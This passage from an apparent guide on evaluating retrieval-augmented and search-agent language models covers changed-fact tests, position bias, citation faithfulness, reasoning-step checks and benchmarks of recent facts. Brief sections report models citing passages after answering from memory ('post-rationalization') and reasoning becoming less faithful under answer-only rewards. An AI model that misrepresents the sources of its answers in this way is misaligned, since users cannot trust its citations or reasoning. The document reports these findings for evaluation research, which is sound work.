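Removal also has trouble separating a model that read a fact from one that already knew it, since both may still give the answer afterward. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, instead change the fact:

1. Find a value, such as a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages but not in the question.
2. Replace it with a false value throughout the passages, including their titles.
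3. Ask the question again.
4. Attribute the claim to the passages if the model gives the new value, and to memory if it gives the old one. If it gives neither, leave the claim undecided.

This is a small knowledge conflict used to find the likely origin of a claim the model has already made. Among six open models from 2024, the share of decided claims that came from memory ranged from 1.2% for Qwen2.5-0.5B to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, with Qwen2.5-14B at 13.3%.

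The details of the edit can change the result. The researchers first left the titles unedited, so a passage about 2029 could still be titled "2016 Summer Olympics". Models could read the original year there, which roughly doubled the measured rate of answering from memory. The size of the change also mattered, as in *ClashEval*. For Qwen2.5-14B, the rate was 8.5% when the new date was two to five years off and 17.6% when it was 120 to 200 years off, so small changes are better. This model also detected many of the edits, and in about a quarter of cases its answer gave both values and disputed the source.

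A model can know an answer and still take it from the passages. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the claims without any passages, but it followed the edited passage on 191 of them. The model's response to a changed fact is therefore better evidence of what it used than its answer without passages, which shows only what it could have recalled.

### Change the order

Retrieved passages usually have no meaningful order, so rearranging them shouldn't change the answer. To test this, the evaluator rotates the passages until each has appeared in every position, which takes five runs for five passages. The evaluator also repeats runs in one fixed order to measure how much the answer varies without reordering.

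CoPE measures position effects within a single text. It splits the text into quarters and calculates, for each quarter,

recall = response sentences that the quarter supports / sentences in the quarter

All six models drew most on the first quarter of the supplied text and least on the last, a pattern that Tao and colleagues call *lost-in-the-later*. Position seems to matter in itself, not only because Wikipedia articles often begin with the most important facts. When the researchers shuffled the sentences for 450 questions, the distribution shifted by only about 5%.

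The prompt was only to "tell me about" a topic, and a short response must omit something, so the result doesn't show that models would miss a fact in the last quarter if a question required it. Instructing Llama 3.2 90B to use only the supplied text and draw on all of it evenly made recall more uniform and raised its English CK score from 70.5 to 78.7.

Reasoning did not remove the effect in CoPE, but *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models' performance varied less with position when they answered questions from several documents. The tasks may explain the difference, since finding one answer requires covering less of the material than writing about a whole topic. *Lost at the End* (2026) cites evidence that the favored position varies between model families.

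Position can also distort a removal test, because deleting a passage moves the later ones forward. Replacing the passage with unrelated text of the same length keeps the later ones in place.

### Citations chosen after the answer

A model may answer from memory and then cite a passage that agrees, which Wallat and colleagues call *post-rationalization*. Some systems do this by design, writing the answer first and then searching for supporting pages. A reader can use their citations to check the answer, but not to find out where it came from.

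For systems that cite while they write, Wallat and colleagues propose two checks. Changing the relevant fact in a cited document should change the statement or lead the model to rely on another source. Adding irrelevant material should not change the citations. Their planted-phrase test on Command R+ is a version of the second check. The 57% rate reported earlier was for passages relevant to the question. The rate for random documents was 12%, so matching words alone were usually not enough to produce a citation.

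The scoring must also count only citations on the claim whose words were planted. Khan and Bhuyan planted phrases in passages that the model had already cited for a different claim. On the planted claim itself, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct moved its citation to the altered passage in 11% to 20% of cases. It cited these passages somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time, but that is not strong evidence of post-rationalization. The figure was 100% without the planted words, because the researchers had chosen only passages that the model already cited.

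Abbas and colleagues' changed-fact test resembles Wallat and colleagues' first check. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory had citations, about the same share as claims from the passages. None of these citations could support the remembered value, because the edit had removed it from every passage.

Classifiers that check whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at telling the two groups apart. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to models citing passages that agree with their answers. That may be true in ordinary use, but in this test the cited passage gave a different value from the answer, so the classifiers also missed a contradiction that a careful reader could have found.

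The best signals compared the model's probabilities for the disputed value with and without the passages. They scored claims from memory higher than claims from the passages about 79% of the time, while removing single passages did so 61% of the time. Even the best signals are too unreliable for warning users about individual citations, because at most 45% of the flagged claims came from memory. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that inputs and outputs alone can't establish whether a citation is faithful, so it changes parts of the model's internal activity to see which ones affect its citations.

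### Check each reasoning step

A model can also reach a correct answer through reasoning that the documents don't support. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) labels each reasoning step as faithful if its claims appear in the supplied text or follow logically from it. It assigns each unfaithful step one of eight error types, such as contradicting the text, attaching a fact to the wrong person, or drawing a conclusion stronger than the premises allow.

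Ten models generated roughly 160,000 chains of reasoning for questions from four datasets. Two datasets require combining facts from Wikipedia passages, and two contain logic questions from exams. Three language models judged every step. The test set consists of 437 chains, with 2,044 steps in total, on which the judges disagreed. Human annotators labelled these chains and agreed closely on which steps were faithful (Cohen's kappa of 0.82).

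In the test set, 44% to 49% of steps were unfaithful on the Wikipedia questions and 29% to 31% on the logic questions. Of the chains with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer. The models may have remembered some of these answers, but they may also have guessed correctly or made errors that didn't affect the conclusion. The rates don't measure how often models make such errors in ordinary use, because the test set contains only cases that were hard to judge.

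Current models are useful but imperfect at finding these errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best F1 score, at 81.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 78.5. F1 combines the share of flagged steps that were unfaithful with the share of unfaithful steps that the model found. Both models scored lower at identifying the type of error, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 72.1 and GPT-5.4 at 58.4.

Rewarding only correct answers can make the reasoning less faithful. When Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B this way, its answers improved but its average faithfulness score fell from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for faithful steps raised the score to 74.6 and improved the answers further. Faithfulness changed much less in the 4-billion-parameter version, rising from 77.3 to 77.7 with the answer reward alone and to 78.7 with both rewards.

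GRACE measures whether the text supports a step, which Pham and colleagues distinguish from whether the step reflects how the model reached its answer. An evaluator can test the second property by changing a fact the step uses in a way that should change the final answer. If the step changes but the final answer doesn't, the answer probably didn't depend on that step.

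## Measure systems that search for their own documents

In the tests so far, the evaluator mostly chose the documents. A *search agent* is a language model that writes its own queries, decides which results to open, and keeps searching until it answers. If search improves its answers only a little, the agent may have missed the right documents, found them but not used them, or already had the right prior on most of the questions. The skill score accounts for the prior by dividing by the headroom, but it can't separate poor searching from poor use of the results.

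### Finding evidence and using it

To separate the two, the evaluator needs a fixed collection in which people have marked the documents that answer each question. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides one with about 100,000 documents for 830 questions from BrowseComp, a set of questions about facts that are hard to find even with a web browser. On average, each question has 6.1 supporting documents and 76 *hard negatives*, which come from web searches on parts of the question but don't support the answer.

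They tested models with two search engines, and then with all the supporting documents placed directly in the input.

| Model | Keyword search | Stronger search engine | All supporting documents supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 83.3% |

Both models could use the evidence when they had it, so most of their failures came from the search stage. Qwen3-32B searched less than once per question on average. The search tool caused some of the loss by showing only the first 512 tokens of each document. When GPT-4.1 could also open whole documents, its accuracy with the stronger engine rose to 43.6%. Supplying the documents also makes the task easier than it is in ordinary use, because the model doesn't have to distinguish them from hard negatives.

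An evaluator can also check the agent's search log after each wrong answer. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, call an error a *retrieval gap* if no document containing the answer appeared in the results, and a *utilization gap* if one did. Retrieval gaps made up 52% to 64% of the errors for five of six open-weight agents, and 48% for the sixth, Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had almost the same accuracy, at 69.2% and 68.6%, but more of Kimi's errors were utilization gaps. Among runs that ended with an answer, retrieval gaps made up 24% of Kimi's errors.

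A search agent may not read a document that appears in its results. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) put a page with the answer at the top of agents' first results, and the agents often didn't open it. Placing the decisive passage directly in the input worked much better. It raised accuracy over a neutral passage by 51.0 percentage points for Qwen3.5-35B and 22.4 points for Nemotron-3-Nano, although each model answered only about 25 questions. Even with the passage in its input, Nemotron used up its search budget and returned no answer in 19 of 51 runs. An evaluator who logs only what appeared in the results would count all these failures as poor use of evidence.

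Better search results don't always lead to better answers. In another comparison, where the conversation already contained a wrong guess, Pagadala and colleagues gave agents 20 results per search instead of five. The share of answer-containing documents that the agents found rose by 8.6 percentage points, but their accuracy changed by about 0.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.0 to 6.0.

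### Small models with the right passage

Small models may fail at the reading stage. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, March 2026) tested five models with 360 million to 8 billion parameters on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Four of them first answered without documents. Pandey labelled a question *known* for a model if the model's answer exactly matched the answer key, and *unknown* otherwise. For Qwen2.5-7B, the largest of the four, 18.5% of the questions were known.

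The models then answered with passages from an ordinary search, and again after a passage containing the answer's exact words was put first. The table shows the share of correct answers for three Qwen2.5 models on the 756 questions for which such a passage existed.

| Questions and passages | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, ordinary search | 4.6% | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Unknown, passage containing the answer | 10.0% | 12.8% | 14.6% |
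| Known, ordinary search | 36.0% | 46.4% | 48.8% |
| Known, passage containing the answer | 43.0% | 54.4% | 58.4% |

The smallest model scored zero in every row. Across the four models, 85% to 100% of the answers to unknown questions were wrong even when the passage contained the answer. With retrieval, the models also got wrong 42% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly without it. The 100% comes from the smallest model, which knew the answers to only 11 questions. For the other three models, the range is 42% to 64%.

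Ordinary search lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's overall accuracy by about 3 points, a skill of −0.04, because its losses on known questions outweighed its gains on unknown ones. With passages that contained the answer, accuracy rose by 4.2 points, a skill of 0.05.

These figures probably exaggerate how badly small models read. Exact matching marks "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which was selected in 1908" as wrong if the key is "Canberra". Accepting such answers would raise the 7-billion-parameter model's score on unknown questions from 14.6% to about 21%. Exact matching can also count a known answer as lost when the model has only put it in a longer sentence. A passage may contain the answer's words without answering the question, and many HotpotQA questions need facts from more than one passage. The split between known and unknown questions also uses the same closed-book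 answers as the baseline, so regression to the mean may account for some of the losses and gains.

Other tests suggest that the passages and scoring matter a lot. In *NanoKnow*, a model with only 1.9 billion parameters answered about 70% of SQuAD questions correctly when it had the original passage. Pandey's four main models also ran in compressed 4-bit form, but compression can't explain the whole result, because an uncompressed Llama-3.1-8B fell from 24.0% without documents to between 16.5% and 17.5% with ordinary search.

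Searching can also make large models get questions wrong that they would otherwise get right. *NoteVQA* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-397B on 252 questions about images, with and without search tools. Search corrected 33 wrong answers but made 28 of the 90 right answers wrong, for a skill of 0.03. The net gain was only five answers, but search changed whether the answer was right on almost a quarter of the questions.

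### How much of a search score comes from memory

*LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) tests whether agents use search to discover answers or mainly to check answers they already suspect. The researchers first gave six models the questions from four benchmarks without any tools, and counted a question as correct if at least one of four attempts was right (*pass@4*). Scores averaged 38.9% across the four benchmarks. On BrowseComp, which is supposed to require search, they ranged from 20.4% to 44.5%.

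MiniMax M2.5 had the highest closed-book score there, but it gained less from search than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had the lowest:

| Model | Closed-book | With search | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 73.0% | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.4% | 69.8% | 0.62 |

MiniMax finished three points ahead, but search removed a larger share of DeepSeek's errors.

Pass@4 can make a model's memory look more reliable than it is, because one lucky guess in four counts as a success. MiniMax answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once in four closed-book attempts. Its average accuracy on a single attempt was therefore between 11.1%, if it got each of those questions right only once, and 44.5%, if it got them right every time. Its single-attempt accuracy with search was 60.4%, so its skill measured on single attempts is between 0.29 and 0.55. The same calculation gives 0.52 to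 0.59 for DeepSeek.

### Search with the evidence removed

The researchers then removed every supporting document from the BrowseComp-Plus collection but kept the hard negatives and irrelevant documents. The search tool still worked but could no longer return anything that supported the right answer. An agent that ignored the results and answered from memory would have a skill of about zero.

| Model | Closed-book (pass@4) | Search without supporting documents (pass@4) | Skill |
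|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% | −0.66 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% | −0.31 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% | −0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% | −0.20 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% | −0.18 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% | −0.21 |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% | −0.27 |

All six models did worse with this search tool than with no search. The paper attributes the drop to *intrinsic knowledge dependence*, meaning agents guess an answer from memory, search for confirmation, and struggle to proceed when they find none.

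Search logs from the intact collection offer some support. Every model examined based more than half of its queries on information that first appeared in its own reasoning rather than in a search result. Later in the search, the share passed 60%. When a search returned a supporting document, the models used its evidence in their reasoning or answer within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time.

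Neither figure proves that the agents were only confirming guesses. Searching to test a guess is a sensible way to solve a puzzle with many clues. An agent may also ignore some of the six or so supporting documents because it doesn't need them all to answer the question.

### Other explanations for the drop

If agents mainly look for confirmation, a wrong guess should make them less likely to find evidence against it. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested this with invented people and events, so the models couldn't know the answers. In some runs, the user suggested a wrong answer before the search began. The document collection always contained evidence for the right answer.

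The suggestion lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol by 42.0 percentage points and that of GPT-5.6 Luna by 43.5. Their searches also returned the opposing evidence less often, by 41.0 and 55.5 points respectively, as we would expect if the models were searching for confirmation. MiniMax M2.5 lost 21.5 points of accuracy, although its searches returned the opposing evidence about as often as before. Xiao and Yu detected no loss of accuracy for Claude Opus 5. Searching for confirmation is therefore a problem in some models, but it doesn't seem to be the main problem for MiniMax, which had the largest drop in *LiveBrowseComp*. The comparison is indirect, because the wrong guess here came from a user, while in the blocked test the agents lost correct answers of their own.

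Differences between the two prompts in *LiveBrowseComp* could also explain part of the drop. The closed-book prompt told models to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain. The default search prompt told them to cross-check sources, "avoid unsupported speculation", and answer once they had enough information. A model that followed both prompts would guess in the closed-book run but withhold the same guess after a search that found nothing useful. The test counts an abstention as a wrong answer, so withholding a correct guess would look like a loss of ability.

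Results from Pagadala and colleagues show that documents on the right topic that lack the answer can make models abandon their guesses. Gemma-4-31B declined to answer 8.5% of the time without documents and 57.8% of the time with them. For Qwen3.5-35B, the rate rose from 2.0% to 41.8%, while Nemotron almost never declined in either case. The conditions weren't identical, because every run without documents included the model's earlier guess, while about a quarter of the runs with documents didn't. The models had also first answered these questions wrongly, so declining was an improvement. Declining as often on questions they had answered correctly would lower their scores.

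Misleading documents are another possible cause, since the blocked collection still contained the hard negatives. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) ran a similar test in October 2026 on easier questions about Wikipedia. They deleted the articles that held the answer, so a correct response could come only from memory. In the ordinary version, the search tool returned irrelevant passages, and 65% of the agents' wrong answers contained words copied from them. They also tried a tool that reported it had found nothing reliable, and a prompt that told the agent to answer "unknown" if it had no evidence.

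The results for Claude Opus 5.5 make it possible to compare these effects:

| What the agent received | Natural Questions: correct | Natural Questions: declined | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages | 41.6% | 0.4% | 41.3% | 2.0% |
| A message that nothing reliable was found | 46.3% | 2.7% | 43.3% | 4.7% |
| Irrelevant passages and the instruction to answer "unknown" | 22.2% | 21.4% | 29.0% | 20.0% |

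Replacing the irrelevant passages with an honest message raised the share of correct answers by only 2 to 5 points, while the instruction lowered it by 12 to 19 points. On Natural Questions, the share of wrong answers fell by only about two points, so the new abstentions mostly replaced correct answers. Chandradevan and colleagues also note that Claude often searches for the answer it already suspects. Opus 5.5 still gave many correct answers when the search couldn't confirm them, so looking for confirmation doesn't by itself make the share of correct answers collapse.

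Opus 5.5 searched only two or three times per question in the ordinary version. Hard negatives could do more damage in *LiveBrowseComp*, which tested different models and allowed an agent up to 250 steps. Even so, the blocked test establishes only that the six agents gave far fewer correct answers after a fruitless search. A change in their willingness to guess is at least as plausible an explanation as dependence on memory, and both may contribute.

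An evaluator could test whether the agent abstains on questions it can answer by requiring a best guess in both runs and counting abstentions separately from wrong answers. If accuracy recovers when the agent has to guess, it could still produce the answer and had been abstaining, which would be the right behavior for a user who wants only answers backed by sources. A further run in which the tool reports that it found nothing would show how much harm the hard negatives do.

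### Questions about recent facts

Another way to separate searching from remembering is to ask about events that the model can't have seen in training. The second part of *LiveBrowseComp* presents a benchmark of 335 questions, each of which depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The facts come from six regularly updated sources on news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes. The researchers removed widely reported events, because models can learn about these within days through further training.

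One question asks for the title of a film about diaspora and the search for home, whose director also plays the lead. The only clue to one of its two production companies is that it shares its name with a budgeting method from the 1970s. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute film released in March 2026.

Annotators wrote the questions, and other people checked that each answer was correct and unique, and that no older page could replace the recent evidence. The team dropped any question that one of three testers solved within 30 minutes. In a separate trial, people solved 31% of these questions and 30% of BrowseComp questions, so the two sets were about equally hard for people.

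All the models scored below 2% without search. With search, the average single-attempt accuracy of the 11 models ranged from 28.0% for MiniMax M2.5 to 43.2% for GPT-5.4, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper describes the drop as roughly 25 to 40 points, but its table shows drops of 13.8 to 35.8 points, nine of which are at least 25.

The skill score helps show how much of the drop comes from losing memorized answers. When the prior is near zero, skill is almost the same as accuracy, so MiniMax has a skill of about 0.28 on the recent questions. Its single-attempt skill on BrowseComp was between 0.29 and 0.55. At the lower end, the loss of memorized answers could explain its whole 32-point drop. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's skill fell from at least 0.52 to about 0.38, so that loss can't explain all of its drop. Partial knowledge may account for some of the rest, since a model that can't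 answer a question from memory may still have learned enough to search in the right place. Recent, obscure pages may also be harder to find with the one search service the researchers used.

The rankings also changed. DeepSeek v3.2 ranked last of the 11 on BrowseComp and sixth on the recent questions. But with 335 questions, a score near 40% has a margin of error of about five points, so small differences in rank mean little.

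Recent questions take a lot of work to make and don't stay useful for long. Training data from after March 2026 could cover the film in the example, and could also include the published questions and answers. The researchers checked only that each answer would stay the same within the 90-day window, so some answers may later become wrong. How long a question stays useful depends on each model's training data, so the evaluator has to repeat the closed-book test with every new model and remove the questions that model can answer.

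Automating question writing saves human work but still takes a lot of computing. For *EvoBrowseComp*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 400 English and 400 Chinese questions whose answers depend on information from 2026. This took about 40,000 GPU hours, and they plan to update the set only once a year, removing questions that most of the leading models can answer without tools. People checked a sample of 400 questions, and 87.8% passed every test of accuracy and clarity.

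On the English questions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 9.0% without tools and 46.2% with them, a skill of 0.41. On the Chinese questions, it scored 14.0% without tools and 38.3% with them, a skill of 0.28. It scored well above zero without tools even though the questions were designed not to be answerable from memory, so recent questions still need a closed-book run.

A limit on tool calls can also lower scores on such questions. EvoBrowseComp allowed 40 calls per question. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 34.5% on the English questions at its high reasoning setting but 16.5% at the maximum setting, where it exceeded the limit on 75.5% of them. The evaluator should report how often an agent ran out of calls, because a higher limit might improve the agent's score without any change in how well it searches or reads.
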